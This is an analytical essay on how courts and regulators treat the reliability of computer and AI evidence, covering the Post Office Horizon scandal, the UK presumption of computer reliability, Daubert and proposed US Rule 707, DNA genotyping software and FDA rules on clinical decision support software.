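The error records came out in a civil case that Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, and more than 550 others brought against the Post Office. In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser held a separate trial about Horizon. Each side had its own computer expert, and both had access to thousands of Fujitsu's internal records.

The most important record was the Known Error Log, in which support staff described faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office had at first resisted disclosing it. Using the log and the individual fault reports, the experts agreed that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that left lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. The number could have been as high as 29. The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, argued that Horizon had processed so many accounts that a bug was very unlikely to explain any one claimant's losses. Fraser rejected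 that approach.

Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change and delete branch data remotely. For years the Post Office had denied that anyone could alter a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified at the trial that his team had done so, and Fujitsu's witnesses had to correct their evidence.

In his December 2019 judgment in *Bates v Post Office*, he found that the original Horizon, in use until 2010, was not remotely robust and that its replacement also had serious problems. Only the version dating from 2017 was reasonably robust. He compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. He concluded that software errors, rather than theft or fraud, could have caused the apparent shortfalls. That conclusion did not establish what had happened at any particular branch, but a criminal defendant would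 have needed to show less than that.

### Two explanations of the injustice

Mason blames the presumption, which he considers false because most computer failures come from software, and a program can appear to work for years while producing wrong results. Defendants "had no means of providing evidence to the court capable of rebutting the presumption". Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned alongside Beamish, connects the repeal of section 69 directly to the imprisonment of Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. She was eight weeks pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010, on her son's tenth birthday.

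The Court of Appeal gave a different explanation when it quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021). It held that the Post Office knew of serious questions about Horizon's reliability but failed to investigate them or disclose them to defendants. The court considered these failures so bad that the prosecutions should never have gone ahead, and it did not need to criticise the presumption. On this account, the law already obliged the Post Office to hand over the error records, and a prosecutor willing to ignore that duty could also have evaded a stricter rule of evidence.

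Misra's trial supports the second explanation more than Arbuthnot allows. Her lawyers challenged Horizon by calling a computer expert and repeatedly asking for Fujitsu's records. The Post Office called a senior Fujitsu engineer, who testified that the system was reliable, so the jury did not have to presume it. A few days before the trial, the Post Office's criminal lawyers had received a report of a newly discovered bug that made discrepancies vanish from a branch's screen, but the defence did not get the report. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office, Simon Clarke, warned that the same engineer had known about bugs and left them out of his evidence. Most of the people the engineer had helped to convict learned of that advice only in 2020.

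The old section 69 might not have helped much either. Fujitsu employees were still signing statements that closely followed its wording long after its repeal. One did so in *Bates*, and Fraser found that the text was a company formula. The Post Office also had an earlier accounting program, Capture, which ran on individual computers in the 1990s. Patricia Owen, a sub-postmistress in Kent who used it, was convicted of theft in 1998, while section 69 was still in force. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Beamish saying in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that by June a group of campaigners and advisers was telling the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

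The presumption still put defendants at a disadvantage. Misra had an expert witness, but few others did. Many pleaded guilty, often on the advice of lawyers who had to take account of a rule that presumed the computer was right unless the client could show otherwise. The presumption also made disclosure harder to get, because a judge asked to order a search of Fujitsu's records would want to know what fault the defendant suspected.

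The two explanations are compatible because silence and lying are different problems. Under the presumption, a prosecutor can win by saying nothing about known bugs. If the prosecutor had to prove reliability, silence would lose the case, and a witness would have to answer questions about the error log. That would probably have stopped many of the weaker Horizon cases. It would not have stopped a witness from giving a false assurance, just as New Jersey's paperwork did not prevent a false calibration certificate. To challenge a false assurance, the defence needs the records themselves.

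The Post Office's own reliance on Horizon was still unreasonable because, unlike the courts, it had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. Sub-postmasters with no history of dishonesty were reporting the same kind of unexplained loss, and its supplier had logged many faults. The Post Office also had access to the people who could have checked these red flags.

### What it would cost to prove that computers work

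Successive governments have defended the presumption on practical grounds. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative minister, told the Lords in April 2024 that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the presumption could impede prosecutors. His Labour successor, Baroness Jones, said much the same that December. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, quoted both in 2026 and used their point against them, asking how evidence so pervasive could be allowed to "remain above the law" (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026).

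The ministers have a point if the rule would apply to all computer evidence. A single fraud case may involve bank records, phone logs, emails and door-entry data, most of it undisputed. But a rule could require proof only for evidence that the other side challenges. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 cases a year use computer output. Spending £500 per case to prove that the computer worked would cost £50 million. If defendants challenge the output in 2 per cent of cases, spending £5,000 on a much more thorough examination in each of those would cost £10 million. The advantage is lost if defendants must first show what went wrong, because they would then face the same difficulty as the sub-postmasters.

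The first check on Horizon would have taken little work, because Fujitsu already kept the error log and could extract a full record of a branch's transactions. But the Post Office's contract allowed only a limited number of extractions a year without extra charge, and the Post Office often prosecuted without requesting one.

Citing a letter from the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, Arbuthnot said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that German systems must meet formal test protocols, and that India has a strict statutory process for authentication, yet their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt". But a rule that binds both sides can keep out a poor defendant's evidence as well as a prosecutor's. In August 2026 the Delhi High Court took up a petition asking for free forensic experts for people on legal aid, who otherwise have to meet India's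 electronic-evidence requirements themselves, according to *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On PIL Seeking Free Forensic Assistance* (Thapliyal, 2026).

### Reform since 2025

As late as May 2022, the government had no plans to review the presumption. Peers tried to change it through a data bill in late 2024 (Post Office Scandal, *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*). The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence from January to April 2025.

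Ministers proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or a fraud detector's output, and to exclude material that a device merely captures or records. They put text messages and photographs in the second group, which seems right, but they also put breathalyser readouts there. This is hard to reconcile with how breathalysers work, since the software error in *State v. Chun* was in how the Alcotest chose its result. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project based at Northumbria University, suggested three tiers of scrutiny: the most for complex probabilistic systems, less for semi-automated technologies, and the least for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. It would also move the burden of proof to the prosecution. In *A framework to update the Common Law presumption*, the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby (2025) proposes intervening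 earlier, by regulating both digital technology and the people who develop it.

The Lords returned to the question when considering the Victims and Courts Bill. Baroness Chakrabarti's first amendment, debated on 11 February 2026, would simply have brought back section 69. The campaign group JUSTICE supported it (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). Levitt said only that the government was evaluating ideas, including a system of assurances suggested by the Law Society, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

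Her second attempt, on 10 March, was better designed. The text, available on Parallel Parliament, would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Rules of court would have had to give parties a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence. This proposal answers most of the objection about cost. Its weak point is the second condition, because a judge in 2010 might well have thought that nobody could reasonably challenge Horizon. Kidron asked in the same debate how anyone could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it.

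Chakrabarti withdrew that amendment too, after Levitt indicated that she preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. The bill, which left the presumption unchanged, became law on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

Two days later the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, considered a draft. Its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer worked correctly. The committee approved the draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates.

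The draft is much narrower than either amendment. It concerns hearsay, meaning statements made outside court that a party relies on as true, and the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes it as encouraging compliance with existing conditions. Under one of these, in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, a party using a machine's output that depends on information a person supplied must prove that the information was accurate. The same section expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated. Better compliance might catch a clerk's typing mistake, but the Dalmellington sub-postmistress typed nothing false, and the fault was in how Horizon processed what she entered.

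The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee signed its next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), on 12 June. The minutes of that meeting do not mention computer evidence, and the rules, most of which took effect on 5 October, leave Part 20, on hearsay, unchanged. The committee had scheduled further meetings for 24 July and 2 October. Even if it adopts the draft, a sub-postmaster accused based on a computer's figures would still have to find the first evidence of a fault.

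## DNA software, artificial intelligence and the rules on expert evidence

A sub-postmaster had to find evidence against Horizon before anyone had to show that it was reliable. In American federal courts, by contrast, a party offering expert evidence must first satisfy the judge that it is reliable. The leading case concerned a drug for morning sickness.

### Daubert and Rule 702

Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with serious birth defects after their mothers took Bendectin during pregnancy. An expert for the drug's maker, Merrell Dow, reviewed more than thirty published studies covering over 130,000 patients and reported that none had found the drug to cause malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube experiments, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of the published data. The lower courts applied the *Frye* test of general acceptance and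 excluded their testimony.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced *Frye* in federal courts. General acceptance became one of five factors that a judge might consider: whether the technique can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. The Court called the inquiry flexible and told judges to examine the expert's method, not the conclusion. The change did not help the families, because the appeal court excluded their experts again in 1995. In a 1999 case about a burst tyre, the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to cover engineers and other technical experts.

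Rule 702 now contains the test in four requirements. A qualified expert may give an opinion if:

1. the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury decide a disputed fact;
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods;
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

An amendment in December 2023 added that the party offering the expert must show the court that the testimony more likely than not meets all four requirements. Many judges had been leaving the requirements for the jury to consider when deciding how much weight to give the testimony, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the rules. A judge who sees only a 40 per cent chance that a method is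 reliable must now exclude testimony based on it, where some would once have let the jury decide.

### How DNA software produces a likelihood ratio

A swab from a gun may hold DNA from three or four people. Laboratories examine about twenty places in the genome. At each one, a person has two versions of a short repeated sequence, one from each parent, and analysts label each version with a number. A mixture shows which versions are present but not whose they are. If there is very little DNA, some versions may not appear, which analysts call drop-out.

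Probabilistic genotyping software compares two explanations of such a mixture: that the suspect contributed to it, or that an unknown person did instead. Its output is a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the laboratory result if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same result if a stranger did

In an invented example, a mixture contains DNA from a victim, whose versions at one place are 11 and 12, and one other person. The laboratory detects 11, 12, 14 and 16, and the suspect has 14 and 16. If the suspect contributed, the laboratory should detect exactly these four versions, so the probability of the result is 1. If a stranger contributed instead, the stranger must also have 14 and 16. When 14 accounts for 10 per cent of the versions in the population and 16 for 5 per cent, the probability of that is 2 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.01. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1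 divided by 0.01, or 100. The software multiplies the ratios from different places, so three places like this one would give a ratio of a million.

If 10,000 other people could have touched the gun, a likelihood ratio of 100 means that about 100 of them would fit the DNA evidence as well as the suspect does. On this evidence alone, the suspect is one of about 101 candidates, so the odds that the suspect contributed are about 1 to 100 rather than 100 to 1.

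The calculation becomes much less certain if version 16 does not appear. The suspect then fits only if 16 dropped out. A stranger fits with two copies of 14, or with a 14 and an 11 or 12 that the victim's DNA hides, or with a 14 and some other version that dropped out. If 11 and 12 each account for 20 per cent of versions, the answer depends heavily on how often versions drop out:

| | Drop-out rate of 20% | Drop-out rate of 5% |
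|---|---|---|
| Probability of the result if the suspect contributed | 0.160 | 0.048 |
| Probability of the result if a stranger contributed | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The same trace counts slightly against the suspect at one drop-out rate and slightly in the suspect's favour at the other. Real programs estimate drop-out from the strength of the signals and randomly sample many thousands of possible combinations, which no analyst could do by hand. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same data can give slightly different ratios.

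The software is also harder to validate than a breath tester, because no mixture comes with a known correct likelihood ratio. Testers can check that the program gives high ratios to contributors and low ones to non-contributors. They can also check how often it wrongly gives a high ratio, because a sound program should give a ratio of 1,000 or more to at most one non-contributor in a thousand. Checking a ratio in the tens of millions this way would take an enormous number of comparisons.

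### STRmix in the Sixth Circuit

Police in Battle Creek, Michigan, found a pistol in a chest in the house where Daniel Gissantaner lived. The chest belonged to his housemate. Gissantaner had a felony conviction, so he could not lawfully possess a gun. The state police laboratory found DNA from three people on the pistol. The program STRmix attributed about 7 per cent of the DNA to Gissantaner, with a likelihood ratio of 49 million.

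The trial judge appointed two experts, heard their evidence and excluded the result. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the federal appeal court for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision after going through the *Daubert* factors:

| Factor | Evidence about STRmix |
|---|---|
| Testing | Laboratories had tried it on mixtures whose contributors they knew |
| Peer review | More than 50 published articles |
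| Error rate | In a study of 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture, it wrongly pointed to about 1 per cent, mostly with low ratios |
| Standards | Guidelines from a national working group on DNA methods |
| General acceptance | More than 45 American laboratories used it, including the FBI's |

This record is strong for the program as a whole but weaker for a trace as small as Gissantaner's. In 2016 a council of scientists advising the President found good evidence for such programs only in mixtures of up to three people where the smaller contributor supplied at least 20 per cent of the DNA. Gissantaner's share was about a third of that minimum. STRmix's developers responded in 2018 with results from 2,825 mixtures tested at 31 laboratories, which covered a much wider range.

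A validated program can still give a different result from another one. In a 2016 New York murder prosecution, TrueAllele gave no statistical support for a link between the defendant, Nick Hillary, and a trace from under the victim's fingernail, but STRmix did. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, and Hillary was acquitted.

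### TrueAllele in New Jersey

A month before *Gissantaner*, a New Jersey appeals court considered what a defendant may examine before a judge rules on the software's reliability. Prosecutors had charged Corey Pickett with murder after a shooting in Jersey City in 2017. The state laboratory could not interpret some of the DNA mixtures, so prosecutors turned to Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele. Pickett's lawyers asked for the program's source code so that their experts could study it before the hearing.

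Cybergenetics offered a supervised inspection of its code, but the reviewer could take only handwritten notes and had to accept liability of $1 million for a leak. The company's founder, Mark Perlin, argued that the code was a trade secret and that validation studies made reading it unnecessary. The code had about 170,000 lines, and one person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish it.

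In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the court ordered access, under a protective order, to TrueAllele's code and the records of its testing, reported bugs and changes. The court was unwilling to make the defence rely on the company's assurances. Reviewers had already found problems in similar programs that had passed validation. New York City's program, for example, dropped some data from its calculations without alerting the analyst. The court also drew on the state's experience with breath-test source code. It did not decide whether TrueAllele was reliable, which was the question for the hearing.

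The two rulings are compatible, since the Sixth Circuit decided what a jury may hear and the New Jersey court decided what the defence may inspect first. They still differ about how much validation can prove. The Sixth Circuit treated a large body of successful tests as enough to admit the evidence, while the New Jersey court thought that a defendant facing a murder conviction should be able to look for faults the tests had missed. The New Jersey approach is better where the program's maker ran most of the tests, and inspection is only a modest burden if a court order protects the code.

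### Experts who could not explain their software

Rule 702 also governs an expert's own reliance on a tool. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collects recent examples in the agenda book for its May meeting. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, the federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert's testimony. He had used one program to score the importance of patents but could not explain how it calculated the scores. He understood a second, AI-based program, but he gave equal value to each of its inputs without justifying that choice.

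In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust dispute, an expert used Microsoft Copilot to check his damages calculation. He could not remember what he had typed, name the sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. The judge entered the same prompt into Copilot several times and got a different figure each time. The court found the expert's calculations untrustworthy.

An engineer in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* fared better. After finishing his report on an allegedly defective splitting maul (a heavy axe for firewood), he asked ChatGPT whether he was right. The judge saw "little risk" in this because the engineer's opinion rested on his decades of experience and his own analysis.

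These courts asked whether the expert had a reason to trust the software's output, or an opinion that did not depend on it. None expected the expert to reproduce the software's work.

### The witness who pressed the button

These rulings may encourage a party with doubtful software to do without an expert, since an expert would have to show that the software is reliable. For example, a police officer could run a facial recognition search and tell the jury that the program had picked out the defendant. The officer offers no expert opinion, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply. Furman describes such a witness as someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

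Other rules offer weak protection. A party that offers a computer record must authenticate it, which means showing that the record is what the party claims. But the party needs only enough evidence for a jury to accept that claim, and a written certificate can sometimes provide it. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, goes further, saying that no evidence rule squarely stops a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026)).

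The committee's agenda book cites *Gatlin v. Welle* as a warning. In that case, St. Louis police arrested and jailed a man largely because of a false facial recognition match. The officers had no training in the software, which searched a database mostly of people of colour who had received traffic tickets. The man sued, and a federal judge let him pursue a claim that the department had failed to train its officers. His lawsuit came after he had been jailed, whereas an evidence rule might have stopped such a match from reaching a jury in a criminal trial.

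In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to close the gap. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) explains that the rule would apply Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would fall under Rule 702. The committee did not want to amend Rule 702 again so soon, and thought a passage about machines would fit awkwardly in a rule for all experts.

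After two hearings and 59 written comments, the committee redrafted the proposal in May 2026:

| | August 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | Anything "machine-generated" | Products of artificial intelligence |
| Standard | A cross-reference to Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written out |
| Proof of reliability | No express requirement for an expert | Ordinarily an expert; other proof in exceptional circumstances |
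| Notice | Not in the rule | Reasonable notice to the other side |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court may accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps |

The committee had considered two stricter versions. One would always have required an expert to establish reliability to the judge, and the other would also have required an expert at trial. Members preferred the middle course because good independent tests might one day make an expert unnecessary.

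The change from machines to AI narrows the rule considerably. The redraft borrows a statutory definition of AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. Parties would therefore not have to prove that an email or a fax is reliable. But the redraft would probably not cover an accounting system like Horizon, whose errors did far more damage than any AI evidence has yet done in court.

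### Objections and replies

Only three of the 59 comments supported the August text without reservation. Another 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

The Justice Department would prefer to have no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee in May that courts had not yet seen the problem of parties offering AI evidence without an expert, and that judges could already demand an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence. She also feared that the rule would cover many established technologies that combine AI with other software. The exemption for generally known facts did not reassure her, because judges apply it subjectively.

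Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished two uses of Cellebrite, which police use to copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may need no expert. If an AI tool then searches the copy for patterns or infers who a suspect's main contacts are, it is doing an expert's work. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that a judge could currently admit the AI tool's output through an ordinary witness without testing its reliability. She expected courts to settle fairly soon which technologies were safe to exempt.

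Roth and Owens have the stronger argument here. A discretionary power helps only if the judge chooses to use it, and the defendant who most needs it may not know enough about the software to ask for it. The Department's worry about scope is more persuasive, since neither the committee nor its critics have found a definition of AI that separates risky programs from ordinary ones.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-oriented legal group that opposed the rule, argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A rule that explains how to offer AI output without an expert could look like permission to do so. The committee denies any such intention in its draft commentary, and the redraft's presumption in favour of an expert addresses much of the criticism.

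Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reported that lawyers at a January hearing were also sceptical. A submission quoted in the hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) called for standards written for machines, so that judges would not have to adapt rules about human witnesses. The committee's reporter, who prepares its drafts, replied that this would subject the same program to different tests depending on whether an expert relied on it.

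Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group that represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, raises an objection that is harder to answer. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, LCJ asks whether the other side can properly test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. Under the redraft, an expert might persuade the judge before trial and never appear before the jury. The draft commentary suggests that opponents could call their own experts or show that the program had produced contradictory results, and that judges could warn jurors that machines make mistakes. A defendant who couldn't afford an expert would have to rely mainly on the warning.

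Bellin would instead treat output that a witness got from an AI system as hearsay, which courts generally exclude unless it falls within an exception for statements that seem trustworthy. Furman's committee doubts that the hearsay rule fits, because the rule exists to secure cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

### Can validation replace an explanation?

Under the draft commentary on Rule 707, a party offering an AI system's output will usually not have shown that the method is reliable if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. The party can still show reliability by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and use validation studies to show a low error rate.

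Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney defend that alternative in a 2025 article excerpted in the agenda book. They borrow a question from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather board an experimental aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one with no explanation but 100 safe flights. Most people would choose the second. *Daubert* itself lists testing and error rates among its factors. But Feigenson and Carney accept that developers of generative AI had not yet published independent tests good enough for court.

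Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argued the opposite in 2024. They reason that *Daubert* requires judges to examine the method, so a judge who accepts a result that nobody can trace has skipped that step. They describe an image system that appeared to recognise horses but had learned to detect a copyright tag found only on the horse pictures.

Both examples are less decisive than they look. An aircraft that crashes once in 34 flights still has about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 safely, so 100 safe flights don't rule out a crash rate much higher than passengers would accept. The horse system would pass any number of tests on pictures from the same collection but quickly fail on pictures without the tag, so better testing would have exposed the fault without anyone explaining how the system worked. As with the Alcotest's lost reading, though, it is hard to know which conditions to vary.

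Validation can reasonably replace a full explanation if the tests are independent, numerous and close to the facts of the case. The draft commentary takes a similar approach. Judges would consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether outsiders can access it for testing, and whether someone could reproduce the output from its records.

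### The October 2026 meeting

The committee decided in May not to publish its redraft for comment. Members wanted to hear first from technologists and practising lawyers at their autumn meeting, scheduled for 15 October in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. They also planned to discuss a separate draft rule on deepfakes.

The project appears to have lost momentum. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" it, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and how to define AI. That wording suggests they had not formally rejected it. The committee approved the minutes of its previous autumn meeting only the following May, so an approved record of the October discussion may not appear until spring 2027.

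Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of the proposed rule could take effect for more than three years. Until one does, a federal judge who doubts an AI system's output can apply a demanding test if an expert presents it, but has no equivalent test if the witness only operated the system.

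## Medical software and the test of independent review

Courts usually wait until a dispute has begun to ask whether anyone can explain a program's output. In American medicine, the question comes up before the program goes on sale, because the answer can decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it.

The FDA has long treated software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In 2016 Congress took some of that software out of its reach. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

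1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern of measurements taken from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, the intention being that the professional will not rely primarily on them.

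The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current interpretation of these criteria. The FDA issued this guidance on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. It is not binding on the agency or developers, and developers may meet the statute's requirements in other ways.

The first two criteria sort software by its inputs. Software that turns a chemical reaction into a potassium level is a device, so the nurse's analyser would be one. A program that finds a low potassium result in the patient's record and warns a doctor who is prescribing digoxin, a heart drug, can escape regulation. One blood glucose result is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Software that analyses such a pattern, or a scan, is a device however well it explains its results. Independent review therefore makes a legal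 difference only for programs that work from records, reports and published research.

### One recommendation or several

The third criterion requires a professional user, so software that advises patients directly is a device. It also requires the software to inform the professional's judgement rather than direct it. A ranked list of treatments meets this criterion, while a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction does not.

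The FDA used to worry more about software that gives a single answer. In its 2022 guidance, it warned that automation bias may occur when software gives one output instead of a list, according to NAMSA's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software*. Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives a specific output still fails the third criterion and is legally a device, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

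One of the agency's examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use. Doctors often have several reasonable antibiotics to choose from, so the example seems to fit the condition only loosely. A doctor who sees only one recommendation must also either trust the developer that there were no good alternatives or work through the alternatives without help.

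### What the clinician should be told

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

| Subject | What the clinician should receive |
|---|---|
| Use | The intended purpose, users and patients |
| Inputs | The medical information the software needs, how to obtain it and how good it must be |
| Method | A plain-language summary of the approach, such as statistical modelling or AI |
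| Data | Enough detail to judge whether the data represent the clinician's own patients |
| Validation | Results of clinical studies, including groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable |
| The patient | Relevant facts about this patient, and any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs |

A developer cannot avoid this requirement by citing trade secrets or complexity. But the guidance also warns against overloading clinicians and suggests putting the most useful information first and the detail behind it.

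Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion no matter what its developer discloses, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the disclosure. A program that estimates the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant can stay outside device regulation if doctors use it for planning, but one that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during the operation is a device. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is also a device.

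The FDA keeps software for urgent decisions under regulation because of automation bias, which it says increases under time pressure, citing a 2004 conference paper on time-critical systems. That supports the policy, but it does not show that clinicians with more time will read the validation data. The statute does not require anyone to check whether they do, since it depends on the software's intended use. The guidance says only that developers may in some cases need to test whether users can understand the information they receive.

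### Two ranked lists

Two of the FDA's examples differ almost only in what the software discloses. The first, which the FDA does not classify as a device, is a program that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for outcomes in similar patients. It gives the oncologist the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, the basis of the ranking and the studies that best match the patient.

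Suppose the patient is 76 and has weak kidneys, and the program ranks drug A above drug B. The oncologist opens the reports and sees that the result for A comes from 600 patients with a median age of 58, none of whom had kidney disease. The result for B comes from a smaller trial of people in their seventies. The oncologist can now prefer B and explain why.

The second program ranks depression treatments in the same way. It also identifies its inputs and intended users, and the decision is not urgent. But it is a device because it doesn't supply the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient. If the trials behind the first-ranked treatment excluded everyone over 65, a psychiatrist treating a 76-year-old would not learn that from the program.

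Its developer could probably take it outside device regulation by adding the missing reports and matches, without changing its rankings. Whether software is regulated therefore depends on what a clinician can inspect, not on how accurate the software is. A mediocre program with good documentation can avoid the FDA review that a better program must go through if it cannot show its sources. This makes sense if the clinician's review can really substitute for the agency's, as it could in the chemotherapy example.

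### Reviewing a tool and reviewing its answer

It is less clear that the substitute works for a model trained on data. In another of the FDA's examples, software analyses the radiologist's report and the rest of the patient's record to recommend follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and provides summary results. The FDA classes it as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives no details of how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity, and does not tell the doctor which variables most influenced a recommendation.

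If the developer corrected the first two faults and published a good validation study, the study might show that two of every 1,000 women for whom the program recommends only routine follow-up have cancer. The doctor could then decide whether the program is good enough to use on patients like these, but still could not tell from the study whether the program had missed a cancer in the woman being examined.

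Correcting the third fault helps somewhat. If the program lists age, breast density and an earlier biopsy as the main influences, the doctor may notice red flags, such as a biopsy that belongs to another patient or a new lump missing from the record. But the list does not show whether the model combined forty variables correctly, and the doctor has no practical way to redo the calculation.

A description of how a model was built lets a clinician review the tool, but not a particular answer. Facts about the patient let the clinician check the inputs as well. The FDA asks for both, and also wants the clinician to see how the software's logic applied to the patient. It still lists AI among the methods a developer may summarise, so it evidently thinks some trained models can pass. A stricter reading of "the basis for such recommendations" would require reasons that a clinician could follow from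 the patient's facts to the advice, which many complex models could not supply.

Generative AI can write such reasons on request, but they are another output and may not describe how the system reached its recommendation. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026), an article on AI misdiagnosis, describes the danger of a fluent but invented chain of evidence, which a clinician at work is less able than the developer to detect. The clinician is better off if the system cites real studies that support its advice, because the clinician can then check the evidence, as the oncologist did, and how the model found it matters less.

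The agency's critics disagree about whether it is too strict or too lenient. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that opponents of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it added conditions that were not in the statute. Goodman and Morgan's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) objects that the revision relaxed key device requirements, while the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the changes as incremental. The four criteria are the same as before, but the change for single recommendations is substantial because many developers of diagnostic AI want to provide a single answer.

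The agency is also considering a graded approach to generative AI that does count as a device. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess the risks of these devices and monitor them after sale. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the framework's factors include how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports that structure but wants the FDA to leave alone software outside the statutory definition of a device. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

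### Whom the maker has to warn

If a software recommendation harms a patient, the doctor may face a malpractice claim. Whether the software's maker also has to pay depends partly on the learned intermediary doctrine, an American rule that courts developed mainly for prescription drugs. Under this rule, a maker that adequately warns the doctor about a product's risks does not have to warn the patient, because the doctor decides what the warning means for that patient. According to Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025), the rule is based on the assumption that doctors know enough to weigh the risks, deal directly with the patient and can best give personal advice. The rule protects makers against claims of failure to warn, but not against claims that the product was badly designed or made.

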